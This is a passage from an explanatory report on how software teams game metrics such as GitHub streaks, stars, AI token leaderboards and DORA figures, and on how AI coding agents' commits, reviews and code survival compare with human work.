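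Manheim recommends imagining in advance how people might game a metric. He also discusses keeping metrics secret, using several at once, and choosing some at random or after the fact. Secrecy can make a system seem unfair and reduce trust in it. A random audit avoids part of this problem because everyone can know the rule without knowing which tests a reviewer will read.

Faking the work must also take nearly as much effort as doing it properly, and an audit can increase that effort. In the coverage example, a test without assertions takes 15 minutes to write, while a proper test takes an hour. If a reviewer sends the test back, the author spends the other 45 minutes after all and may lose another hour to an extra review cycle. If p is the chance of being caught, the test without assertions takes an expected 0.25 + 1.75p hours. Leaving out the assertions saves time on average unless reviewers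 catch at least 43% of such tests.

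## How have software teams gamed the numbers they were measured by?

Developers change how they work to raise numbers that other people can see. The most reliable evidence concerns two public counts on GitHub, activity streaks and stars. Evidence from inside companies comes mainly from interviews and employees' accounts, and the best-documented recent cases involve rankings of how much staff use AI. None of this evidence is about churn, review cycles or coverage, so it doesn't show how far those metrics have been gamed.

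### The removal of GitHub's streak counters

Until May 2016, every GitHub profile showed the developer's current and longest streaks, counted in consecutive days with at least one contribution. A contribution could be a commit, a pull request or an issue (a bug report or a request). On 19 May GitHub removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment, because developers had neither chosen nor expected it. They reconstructed the daily streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions.

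| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks over 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with a single contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Contributions made at weekends, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

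The first two rows compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 and of 2017, and the others compare the year before the change with the year after. The share of developers on a streak of 20 days or more also fell right after the removal, one of the largest drops in three years, so the counters had evidently encouraged some developers to continue their streaks.

Their effect on everything else was small. Weekend work fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point overall, and by about a third of a point among developers with long streaks. Moldon and colleagues also estimated the immediate drop by fitting a trend to the weeks around the change and looking for a jump. The estimated drop in the weekend share was 9.9 percentage points with one week on each side, 3.7 with two and 2.4 with three. Because the estimate shrinks so much as the window widens, it is a poor guide to the size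 of the effect. The weeks after the change also included the Memorial Day weekend in the United States, when many people take time off. When they repeated the analysis with false dates, no earlier week in 2016 showed as large a drop, but some weeks in September and October came close.

Single-contribution days are the closest thing in the data to gaming, because one contribution a day is the least a developer can do to keep a streak alive. Near the end of long streaks, such days made up more than 40% of the total before the change and about 36% after it, so most of them had nothing to do with the counter. Even the four-point fall may partly reflect a change in who kept long streaks. Developers who kept up a 60-day streak without a counter were probably busier than those who gave up, and losing the less busy developers would lower the share even if nobody changed their habits.

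Moldon and colleagues also argue that the counters spread streaking between friends, but their evidence for this is weaker. Before the change, 25% of developers who had ever had a streak of at least 32 days were connected to another such developer, compared with 11% a year later. But the later figure counts only streaks from the previous 12 months, so there were bound to be fewer such developers. Both figures are nine or ten times what a random distribution of streaks would produce.

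Some of the developers had joined a public challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many stopped between day 100 and day 105, both before and after the counters disappeared. Moldon and colleagues cite similar behaviour on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where users change what they do as they near a badge threshold and soon return to their old habits.

Moldon and colleagues think it unlikely that people who logged in to make one contribution did useful work, which is plausible but untested because they did not examine the code. The counts still matter for defect prediction because predictors often use the number of commits to a file or by an author. A developer who corrects one spelling mistake every evening raises both. Developers can also change the date on a commit to create a streak without working on those days. Moldon and colleagues removed the obvious cases and assumed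 that the rest were rare.

### Fake stars

GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show that they like it. Developers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge startups, so there is a market for fake stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. In the simpler one, an account stars a single repository and does almost nothing else. In the other, at least 50 accounts act together on at least ten repositories, each of which gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. The second pattern is hard to hide because sellers have to deliver the stars on time, even if they make the accounts look realistic.

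The search flagged 6.0 million stars, about 2% of the total. Sellers seem to star popular projects as cover, so a few fake stars do not show that a project bought any. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of its new stars. They found 18,617 such repositories. At the peak in July 2024, repositories with campaigns made up 17% of all those that gained 50 or more stars that month.

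An outsider can't prove that any particular star is fake, but two checks suggest that the method works. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. Also, 90% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The second check is less direct, since GitHub may have deleted many of those repositories for spreading malware rather than for buying stars.

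Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were traps for people who downloaded them. Such fraud has little to do with how software teams behave when they are measured. The surviving repositories are more relevant because they include many AI and blockchain projects, some of them startup products, whose owners may have hoped that a high count would attract real users.

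Fake stars were followed by only small, brief gains in real ones. When a repository gained 1% more fake stars in a month, it gained about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after that. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month. The association between fake stars and later real ones turned slightly negative after the first two months, but this doesn't establish that fake stars do long-term harm, because owners who buy stars may have weaker projects to begin with.

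The accounts mostly gave stars and rarely opened issues or pull requests or wrote comments, which take more effort. In the largest group, 78% of the accounts, stars made up 96% of all activity. For another 15% of the accounts, much of the activity was uploading commits and creating repositories. He and colleagues suspect that some of this was artificial code meant to avoid detection, so people apparently fake commit histories too when they have a reason. Fake stars could affect research on defects, because researchers often use star counts to choose which projects to study.

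### Targets inside software teams

Most of what is known about targets at work comes from people who have managed software projects or advised people who manage them. Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) combines an economic model with interviews with eight experts on software measurement. Austin calls the outcome that Campbell's law predicts "dysfunction". Even if a manager intends to use a metric only to direct attention, staff have to believe that the figures will never be used in their appraisals, and Austin argues that this is hard to guarantee.

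Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen, in *Getting What You Measure* (2012), describe four mistakes they had seen as software consultants. Teams read a metric without its context, rely on a single metric, or collect so many that nobody can interpret them. The fourth, which they call "treating the metric", is making changes only to improve the number. They don't measure how often teams make any of these mistakes.

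Lines of code are the standard example of a bad target. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely recalls that managers once judged programmers by how many lines they wrote per day or month, and argues that anyone can inflate that number with repetitive or throwaway code. This is an experienced observer's opinion, not a measurement.

Other common targets can be gamed in similar ways. Story points are a team's own estimates of how large its tasks are, so a team that must complete more points can raise its estimates. A team judged by its number of open bugs can record three faults as one, and a reviewer judged by speed can approve a change without reading it. A team with a coverage quota can write tests without assertions. It is easy to find developers who say they have seen such things, but we can't tell from their stories whether one team in fifty does this or most of them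 do. The stories also leave out teams that responded to a target by doing better work, because that is less interesting to tell.

### Tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon

Many more examples came from several technology companies in 2026, where some employees began using as many AI tokens as possible to look like enthusiastic users, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about four characters of English, and companies usually pay for AI by the token.

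A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Munis assumes a price of $5 per million tokens, which puts the top user's cost at $1.4 million. The same price would put the company's total at about $300 million. Gergely estimates the total at $900 million at list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more after discounts.

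These totals do not separate waste from useful work, and some of the top users may have been doing something valuable. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. But engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which anyone could confirm by reading their prompts, and that many developers left an agent running and got little from it. One said that some outages seemed to result from careless AI-generated code. These are anonymous accounts from a few people, and nobody has published the outage records that would test them.

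The leaderboard closed in April, within days of the first press report. Its closing notice described it as a bit of fun and gave the leak of its data as the reason for closing. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down by choice, without being asked. Gergely suspects that the company had realised how much waste the ranking encouraged. One long-serving engineer suggested that Meta wanted more AI use because the records could help train its next coding model, but offered no evidence beyond that motive.

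Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their token counts. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had said token use would not affect performance reviews, but that several employees feared managers were watching anyway, which is the difficulty Austin described.

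Amazon gave several explanations for closing KiroRank on 29 May. The internal announcement, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), said the ranking and its badges had achieved their purpose because most staff were now aware of what AI could do. A spokesperson said that employees had built it as a trial and that it was never a formal or approved tool. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that its creators had "good intentions" but that it had led to extra costs.

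Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating, including one whose managers had complained that they weren't using AI enough. That employee said they had automated prompts unrelated to the job, and described it as the most fun they had had at work. Treadwell's remark supports the employees on cost. It is also consistent with the announcement, since a ranking can persuade people to try a tool and later reward them for wasting it. The managers' complaint is harder to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it does not treat individual AI use as a performance metric, though those managers may have ignored the policy.

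### How the form of a target shapes the response

Staff at other companies responded differently to different displays of AI use. An engineer at Microsoft, which also had a leaderboard, told Gergely that they only wanted to avoid looking like they used too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation and had it build features nobody wanted, then threw the features away.

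Salesforce showed its developers a minimum expected spend, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Developers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and according to an engineer there, many worked out the average and spent slightly more. A ranking encourages a few people to compete for the top, while a minimum encourages everyone else to finish just above it, much as the participants in the coding challenge stopped soon after day 100. A sudden cluster of values just above a threshold is therefore a warning sign of gaming for any metric, but it isn't proof, since people can also reach a threshold by honest work and then stop.

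Gergely regards Shopify as a company that avoided the problem. It introduced a token leaderboard in 2025, later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition, and automatically cut off access when someone's spending jumped. Its head of engineering also asked the highest spenders what they were working on, which would embarrass anyone who had wasted tokens. But the evidence that this worked comes from the same person. Checking how many tokens people use also evidently doesn't ensure that the output is good. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Shopify's chief executive complained that some workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that colleagues then had to spend time reviewing.

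### What token counts can show

Token counts measure how much people use AI and don't directly measure the quality of the code. An engineer can spend a million tokens on fixing a serious fault or on a program that nobody will run. These cases are good evidence that professional developers will inflate a number once it affects their standing, even where the employer has promised that it won't affect their pay. They are not evidence that developers inflate coverage or artificially reduce churn. Manipulating those metrics leaves traces in code that colleagues read, whereas wasting tokens has almost no consequences for the person who does it.

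The companies' goal also matters. Roytburg quotes an analyst, Gil Luria, who disliked the Amazon ranking but pointed out that most people won't try something new without an incentive. If the goal was to get reluctant developers to open the tool, some pointless prompts may have been acceptable. That defence is weaker for the people at the top of the ranking, who already knew how to use the tool.

Amazon replaced token counts with "normalized deployments", which the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. This is closer to what the company wants, but it doesn't measure whether the code works well. Depending on how Amazon normalizes the count, a developer might also be able to raise it by splitting one change into several.

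Amazon has not abandoned the older figures either. In October 2026 Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer there, revised the company's guidelines for developers. According to Osmonbekov, Terkowitz (2026) called token and line counts "deeply flawed" in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* and warned against making them targets. But he also wrote that the company's metrics of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He advised managers to compare the tenth of their team that uses AI least with the tenth that uses it most, and to find out why the first group uses so little and whether the second group's output has risen to match.

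That is a sensible use of a noisy number, because it leads to a conversation instead of a score. The correlation is weak support for encouraging more token use, because engineers with more work will both use more tokens and produce more, even if the extra tokens contribute nothing. The guidelines also say that staff may consider these metrics when thinking about their careers, which an ambitious engineer could reasonably read as a reason to keep their token count up.

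### Does gaming a metric lead to more defects?

Few studies measure defects before and after a metric becomes a target. Moldon and colleagues measured activity, He and colleagues measured stars, and the reports on tokens describe spending. The outages at Meta are the only evidence that connects a targeted metric to faults in running software, and that evidence is one developer's impression.

A company could study the question directly by setting a coverage target for 50 randomly chosen teams, leaving 50 others alone, and comparing the two groups' coverage, mutation scores and defects after a year. If the target raised coverage but didn't change mutation scores or defects, the teams probably wrote tests that check very little. If mutation scores rose and defects fell, the target helped. The company could also check whether coverage still predicts which code fails among the teams with a target.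 It would need to count defects that the teams don't record themselves, such as those in customer complaints, because a team under pressure may file fewer bug reports.

Such a study would have to be large. If each team has about ten of these defects a year, each group will have about 500, and the groups could easily differ by 12% by chance. At the rate Kochhar and colleagues found for branch coverage, a target that raised coverage by 20 points would reduce defects by only about 6%. Detecting that would take more than four times as many teams, even if the teams were otherwise identical, and few companies could spare that many.

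## What do vendor dashboards count, and does it track quality?

Few companies run experiments on their own metrics, but many buy a dashboard that computes them from repository and deployment records. Managers use the figures to follow their teams and to judge whether AI tools are worth the cost. GitKraken sells a dashboard to measure AI's effect on productivity. Its *Your agents write more code. What happened to your DORA metrics?* (2026) describes a survey of 554 developers and engineering leaders in which 84% thought AI made them more productive, but only 20% could measure it.

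| Figure | Usual calculation | Link to defects |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from commit to deployment | Not established |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments in a period | Not established |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs an urgent fix | Measures the response to failures, not their number |
| Change fail rate | Deployments that need an urgent fix ÷ all deployments | Direct, but only for failures that someone notices quickly |
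| Deployment rework rate | Unplanned deployments after an incident ÷ all deployments | Direct, with the same limit |
| Pull requests per engineer | Merged pull requests ÷ engineers | Not established |
| Cycle time | Time from first commit, or from opening the pull request, to merge or release | Mixed |
| Short-term churn | Share of changed lines that developers revise within about two weeks | Not established for this version of churn |
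| Acceptance rate | AI suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | Not established |
| AI share | Lines or commits written with AI ÷ all lines or commits | Not established |

### DORA's delivery measures

The first five figures come from DORA, a research group that has surveyed software teams since 2014 and been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Harvey's *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* groups the first three as throughput and the last two as instability. GitLab's *DORA Metrics* still uses an older set of four, which has no rework rate and counts recovery time as instability. Two dashboards can therefore give the same team different results under the same heading.

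Both rates are simple to compute. In an example from the CD Foundation, a team that makes ten deployments, three of them unplanned, has a rework rate of 30%. The rates come closer to counting defects than anything else on a typical dashboard, but they miss defects that don't prompt an urgent fix. A checkout page that crashes counts because the team has to repair it at once, but a rounding error that overcharges customers by a cent for a year does not count if it is corrected in a planned release.

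According to Harvey, DORA's research shows that the five measures predict better organisational performance and staff well-being. That evidence comes largely from DORA's own surveys, and neither outcome is a count of defects.

### Output, speed and AI use

Counts of pull requests measure activity. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which two similar counts, commits and lines added, correlated moderately to strongly with perceived productivity. Neither count depends on whether the code works. In an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the journalist Jennifer Riggins quotes Anthropic as merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Her first reaction was to wonder what all the changes were for, which the count doesn't show.

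Cycle time is ambiguous for the same reasons as time to approval, since careful review and idle waiting both lengthen it.

Circei (2026), who runs the dashboard company Waydev, points out in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that acceptance rate and AI share measure whether developers use the tools, not whether the tools help. A suggestion still counts as accepted if the developer deletes it a minute later. AI share depends heavily on whether it is measured in lines or commits. If AI wrote one line of a 1,000-line commit, the share is 0.1% by lines, but the whole commit may count as AI-assisted. According to LeadDev, a study by GitKraken and GitClear, another dashboard company, found that a quarter of all commits are AI-assisted. One estimate in the research that He and colleagues review is that moving to 30% AI use raised quarterly commits by 2.4%, a small gain in output that doesn't show whether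 the extra commits were any good.

### Splitting one pull request into five

Suppose a developer has finished a 500-line feature that contains one serious bug, and a colleague reviews 100 lines an hour. The developer can open one pull request, or five of 100 lines each, opening each one when the previous one merges. Every merge triggers a deployment. After the last deployment, the bug shows up and the team deploys an urgent fix.

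| | One pull request | Five pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests for the feature | 1 | 5 |
| Average time from opening to merge | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Change fail rate | 1 of 2 deployments (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Rework rate | 1 of 2 deployments (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Time until the whole feature is merged | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Serious bugs that reach users | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows improve, although the code, the bug and the reviewer's work are identical.

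Splitting can also help. Harvey recommends small changes because they are easier to reason about and to recover from, and reviewers comment less on each file when a pull request contains many files. A team that splits its work might therefore catch the bug. But the figures improve whether or not anyone catches it, so a manager would need a count that splitting alone can't improve, such as serious bugs per month.

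The same arithmetic may explain part of a well-known DORA result. Harvey writes that speed and stability are not a trade-off, because most teams that do well on one also do well on the other. Teams that ship in smaller pieces deploy more often, so the same number of bugs gives them a lower fail rate.

### What DORA and the vendors advise

Harvey warns against turning the measures into goals, such as requiring every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year. He cites Goodhart's law and expects teams to game such goals. He also advises against competing with other teams or comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system. He recommends using several measures, chosen so that improving one tends to worsen another, instead of a single number. This is sensible in general, but it would not detect the splitting of pull requests, which improves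 the throughput and instability measures together.

The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends discussing the measures in a team's regular review meetings, which it says is often more effective than using detailed tracking tools. Circei would keep DORA's measures as diagnostics but not as a scoreboard, and would report AI use separately from its effects. In his view, companies that confuse AI use with its effects end up with leaderboards of token use.

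None of these sources compares teams that follow the advice with teams that don't. The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon support the warning about competition, but they are not evidence that discussing the same numbers quietly improves the code. The products can also conflict with the advice. Harvey wants the measures applied to one application or service at a time, whereas GitKraken advertises a dashboard that shows which developers get real value from agents.

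### GitClear's churn reports

GitClear's reports are a common source for the claim that AI makes code worse. The first (GitClear, 2024) covered 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. It defined churn as the percentage of lines that developers reverted or updated within two weeks of writing them. Defect researchers usually define code churn more broadly and also count edits to old code.

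The report projected that churn would double in 2024 from its level in 2021, before AI assistants were common. Some articles have since reported this projection as a measurement. The follow-up, GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025), covered 211 million lines and found an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks of five or more lines within a year, according to a summary by andygauge. It also describes more short-term churn and fewer moved lines, which GitClear treats as a sign that developers reuse less code. GitClear's study with GitKraken covered 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026 and found duplication 81% above its level before AI, LeadDev reports.

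GitClear sells software that measures churn, so it profits when managers worry about churn. Its 2025 report is available only to readers who provide a business email address. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and some are favourable to AI. In a January 2026 study listed in GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, but also 9 times as much churn.

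Heavy users' ninefold churn is less alarming relative to their output. If they wrote four times as much durable code as non-users, they had 2.25 times as much churn per durable line. If they wrote ten times as much, they had slightly less churn per durable line than non-users. GitClear acknowledges that the productivity gap partly reflects who uses AI most. Heavy users may have written more code than their colleagues before they had AI.

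A rise in short-term churn shows that developers are revising more of their new code soon after writing it, but not why. In the shipping function from the section on coverage, a developer who corrects `>` to `>=` the next day adds to churn, while one who never notices the mistake keeps churn low and leaves the defect in place.

The two-week window can also make churn rise just because a team works faster. Suppose a team always rewrites 10% of its new lines after trying out a feature. If the trial used to come after 20 days, none of this rewriting counted as short-term churn. If AI helps the team reach the trial in five days, short-term churn rises from zero to 10%, although the team rewrites as much as before.

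A trend across years also reflects changes other than AI, including changes in which companies were in the data. In a study of Windows, relative churn predicted defect density, but the study measured all changes between two releases and did not separate out early revisions. Testing whether short-term churn predicts defects would require following the revised code and counting its later bugs.

### DORA's surveys on AI and instability

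DORA's 2024 survey associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to andygauge. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) associated AI adoption with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. It drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The report suggests that teams have adapted to work faster, while the systems that should catch failures have not kept up.

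The report's summary describes AI as improving throughput and increasing instability, but a survey at one point in time can't establish either effect. Teams that deploy often and tolerate failures may also adopt AI sooner. The same people report their AI use and their team's performance, so enthusiasm or frustration can affect both answers. The change of sign between the two years could reflect better tools, more practice or different respondents. Riggins notes that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent, so most of that year's answers concern older kinds of assistance.

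DORA decided not to run a survey in 2026, so a newer one won't settle these questions soon. Its 2026 report on the return on AI spending includes a sample calculation in which the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% and downtime costs an extra $344,000. InfoQ (2026) explains that the rise is an assumption built into the calculator, so it shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

Circei regrets the loss of a benchmark from a party with no product to sell, and advises readers to discount vendors' figures, including his own. Faros AI, another vendor, tracks activity directly instead of surveying developers. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that in 2025 AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests, but delivery across the whole organisation stayed flat and bugs per developer rose by 9%. In the company's 2026 data, merged pull requests per developer rose by only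 16.2% and bugs per developer by 54%, which would mean about a third more bugs per pull request.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the 2026 data, which cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, also show an 861% rise in churn. Osmani finds the case against AI code quality convincing because organisations with competing interests keep reaching similar results. However, many of these organisations share an interest in selling tools to measure or check code. Faros AI followed teams as they moved from low to high AI use, and other things may have changed in those teams at the same time.

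### Cursor adoption in open-source projects

He et al. were not selling a dashboard, and they used a stronger design. They matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 projects that had not added one but had similar recent activity. They then compared how the two groups changed over the same months, which controls for lasting differences between projects and for trends that affect all of them.

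In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. The gain had faded after two months, and over the whole period it averaged 28.6%. The number of commits did not change significantly. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30.3% and stayed high. Complexity rose by 41.6% and also stayed high, although the paper's discussion section gives the increase as 25%.

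Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. In a second model that accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. Slower work followed increases in complexity and warnings. He et al. calculate that this slowdown alone probably can't explain why the gain in speed disappeared, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing the configuration file.

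The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant and is far below GitClear's figures. The results aren't directly comparable, because SonarQube usually ignores a repeated block unless it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens, while GitClear's 2025 report counted blocks of five lines. GitClear also compared years, whereas He and colleagues compared adopters with other projects in the same months. If developers everywhere began to duplicate more code, perhaps because many already used other AI tools, GitClear's comparison would show the rise but He and colleagues' would not.

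DORA's findings agree only loosely with those of He and colleagues. Both associate AI with faster work and some drawbacks, but DORA asked about failed deployments, while He and colleagues measured how hard the code may be to maintain. He and colleagues did not count defects, and some SonarQube warnings are false alarms. Companies with compulsory review and dedicated testers might catch problems that volunteers miss. The data end in August 2025, so the effects of current agents could be larger or smaller.

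## Do these metrics mean the same when AI agents write the code?

Researchers fitted nearly all the predictors described so far to human-written code, so the predictors depend on human habits. A large commit is probably risky because its author had to keep many things in mind at once, and several review cycles often mean the author found the task hard. An agent may produce a large commit because generating code takes it little effort. The same amount of churn could then go with more or fewer defects than it does in human-written code, and people would misjudge risk from the metric even if nobody had optimized for it.

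### How agents' changes differ from people's

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories for *Agent or Human?*. Between June 2025 and August 2026, the median human commit changed 21 lines and had a nine-word message. The median commit by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 60 lines and had a 65-word message. GitHub Copilot's commits were much closer to human ones, at 26 lines and 14 words. Human commits have grown from a median of 16 lines in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because some now contain undisclosed AI-written code.

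Agents also differ from people in code review, but not all in the same direction. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. The table gives Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random agent pull request has the higher value minus the chance that a random human one does. Zero means neither tends to be higher.

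| Agent | Commits | Comments | Changed lines | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Copilot | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Cursor | 0.01 | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Devin | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Codex | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| All agents | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.15 |

The differences partly cancel out in the last row, so a defect model with a single variable for "written by AI" would miss most of them.

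Some of these gaps may reflect where review takes place. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes how a developer starts a task in Codex, OpenAI's agent, and checks the result before opening a pull request. Any corrections made at that stage do not appear in the pull request. Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, opens its own pull requests, so its corrections are recorded there. In one project, a reviewer told Devin not to edit a certain file, and undoing the edit completely took another round. Codex may have fewer review cycles than Devin partly because its users check and correct the code before opening the pull request.

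Test coverage may also mean something different when agents write the tests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Hora and colleagues in which 23% of agent commits changed test files, compared with 13% of human commits. Agents also used more mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test with a mock payment service can run the code that charges a card without checking whether the real service would accept the request. Heavier use of mocks would make coverage a weaker sign of good testing, although the number of mocks doesn't show how many faults the tests miss.

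Author experience, which defect models usually measure by counting earlier commits, has become harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to October 2025, but searching for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. The study identified the rest from notes in the commit messages, and most of those commits presumably appear under the name of the developer who ran the tool. That developer's count rises even if they barely read the code. For Devin, which has its own account, the count mostly measures how much people have used it.

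A study's data also determines which agents it can describe. Most studies of agent-written code use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests, 87% of them from Codex. Khosravani and Mockus found that looking only at pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code, and looking only at commits misses nearly all Codex users. Findings about "agents" from AIDev therefore provide little evidence about Claude Code.

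### How long agent-written code lasts

If agents write throwaway code, developers should have to change it soon after the merge. Published studies disagree about whether this happens. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman and colleagues asked how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure code survival. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 AIDev repositories. Agents opened 1,470 of the pull requests, and people opened the other 1,332. The researchers separated Devin from four agents that developers supervise more closely: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

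Most lines were still unchanged when the data ended in December 2025, so nobody could calculate their average lifetime. Rahman and colleagues instead used hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which untouched agent and human lines change. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 untouched human lines change on a given day and 8 of every 1,000 agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 0.8.

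The uncertainty of a hazard ratio depends on whether lines are treated as independent. If one commit reformats a file and alters 500 lines, a simple analysis counts 500 separate events, although one developer made a single decision. Clustering the errors by repository accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, so precision depends much more on the number of projects than on the number of lines. With all lines treated as independent, the 95% interval for Devin's hazard ratio was 0.88 to 0.91, which would establish that its code lasts longer than human code. With clustering, the interval was 0.43 to 1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code changing at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the human rate.

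Rahman and colleagues then ran 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents. They varied how they traced lines through the history, which files they included, what they counted (lines, blocks of lines or pull requests), and whether renaming or reformatting counted as a modification. Half of the analyses compared agent and human code across all repositories, and half only within the same repository. The table shows in how many analyses agent code lasted longer than human code, changed sooner, or showed no significant difference.

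| Code and comparison | Clustered by repository | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 13 longer, 9 none, 0 sooner | 21 longer, 0 none, 1 sooner |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | 11 longer, 10 none, 1 sooner | 21 longer, 0 none, 1 sooner |
| Devin, across repositories | 1 longer, 18 none, 3 sooner | 5 longer, 2 none, 15 sooner |
| Devin, within repositories | 0 longer, 22 none, 0 sooner | 11 longer, 4 none, 7 sooner |

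For the supervised agents, the hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, so the direction hardly depended on the method. The two exceptions counted blocks of lines and followed them by line number, which proved unreliable, as a hand check found that only 36% of the modifications reported this way had really happened. Across the 44 analyses, significant results were more common than when Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels at random.

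The size of the effect is much less certain. Nearly half of the clustered analyses showed no significant difference, and Copilot was the only supervised agent whose individual result was significant (a hazard ratio of 0.65 within repositories).

Devin's result depended on how the lines were weighted, largely because of one pull request to pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, 42% of all the Devin lines, and only 4.8% of its lines had changed by the end of the study. With every line counted equally, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, but it was 1.42 without that pull request. It was 1.19 when each pull request had equal weight and 1.56 when each block of added lines did. The supervised agents' lines were spread over many more pull requests, and their ratio stayed between 0.72 and 0.89 under all three weightings.

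Also, only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, compared with 128 for the supervised agents. With so few, the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at about three times the human rate or a third of it, so the 22 results of "no difference" are not evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

Even the result for supervised agents may partly reflect timing. In the team's earlier study, *Will It Survive?*, half of the supervised agents' pull requests had merged by 18 June 2025, while half of the human ones had merged by 9 April. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so the comparison doesn't rule out a real advantage. All the code dates from before August 2025, and current agents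 are much more capable.

An average is also a poor guide to any one project. In wandb/weave, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the agents had added only 30 lines.

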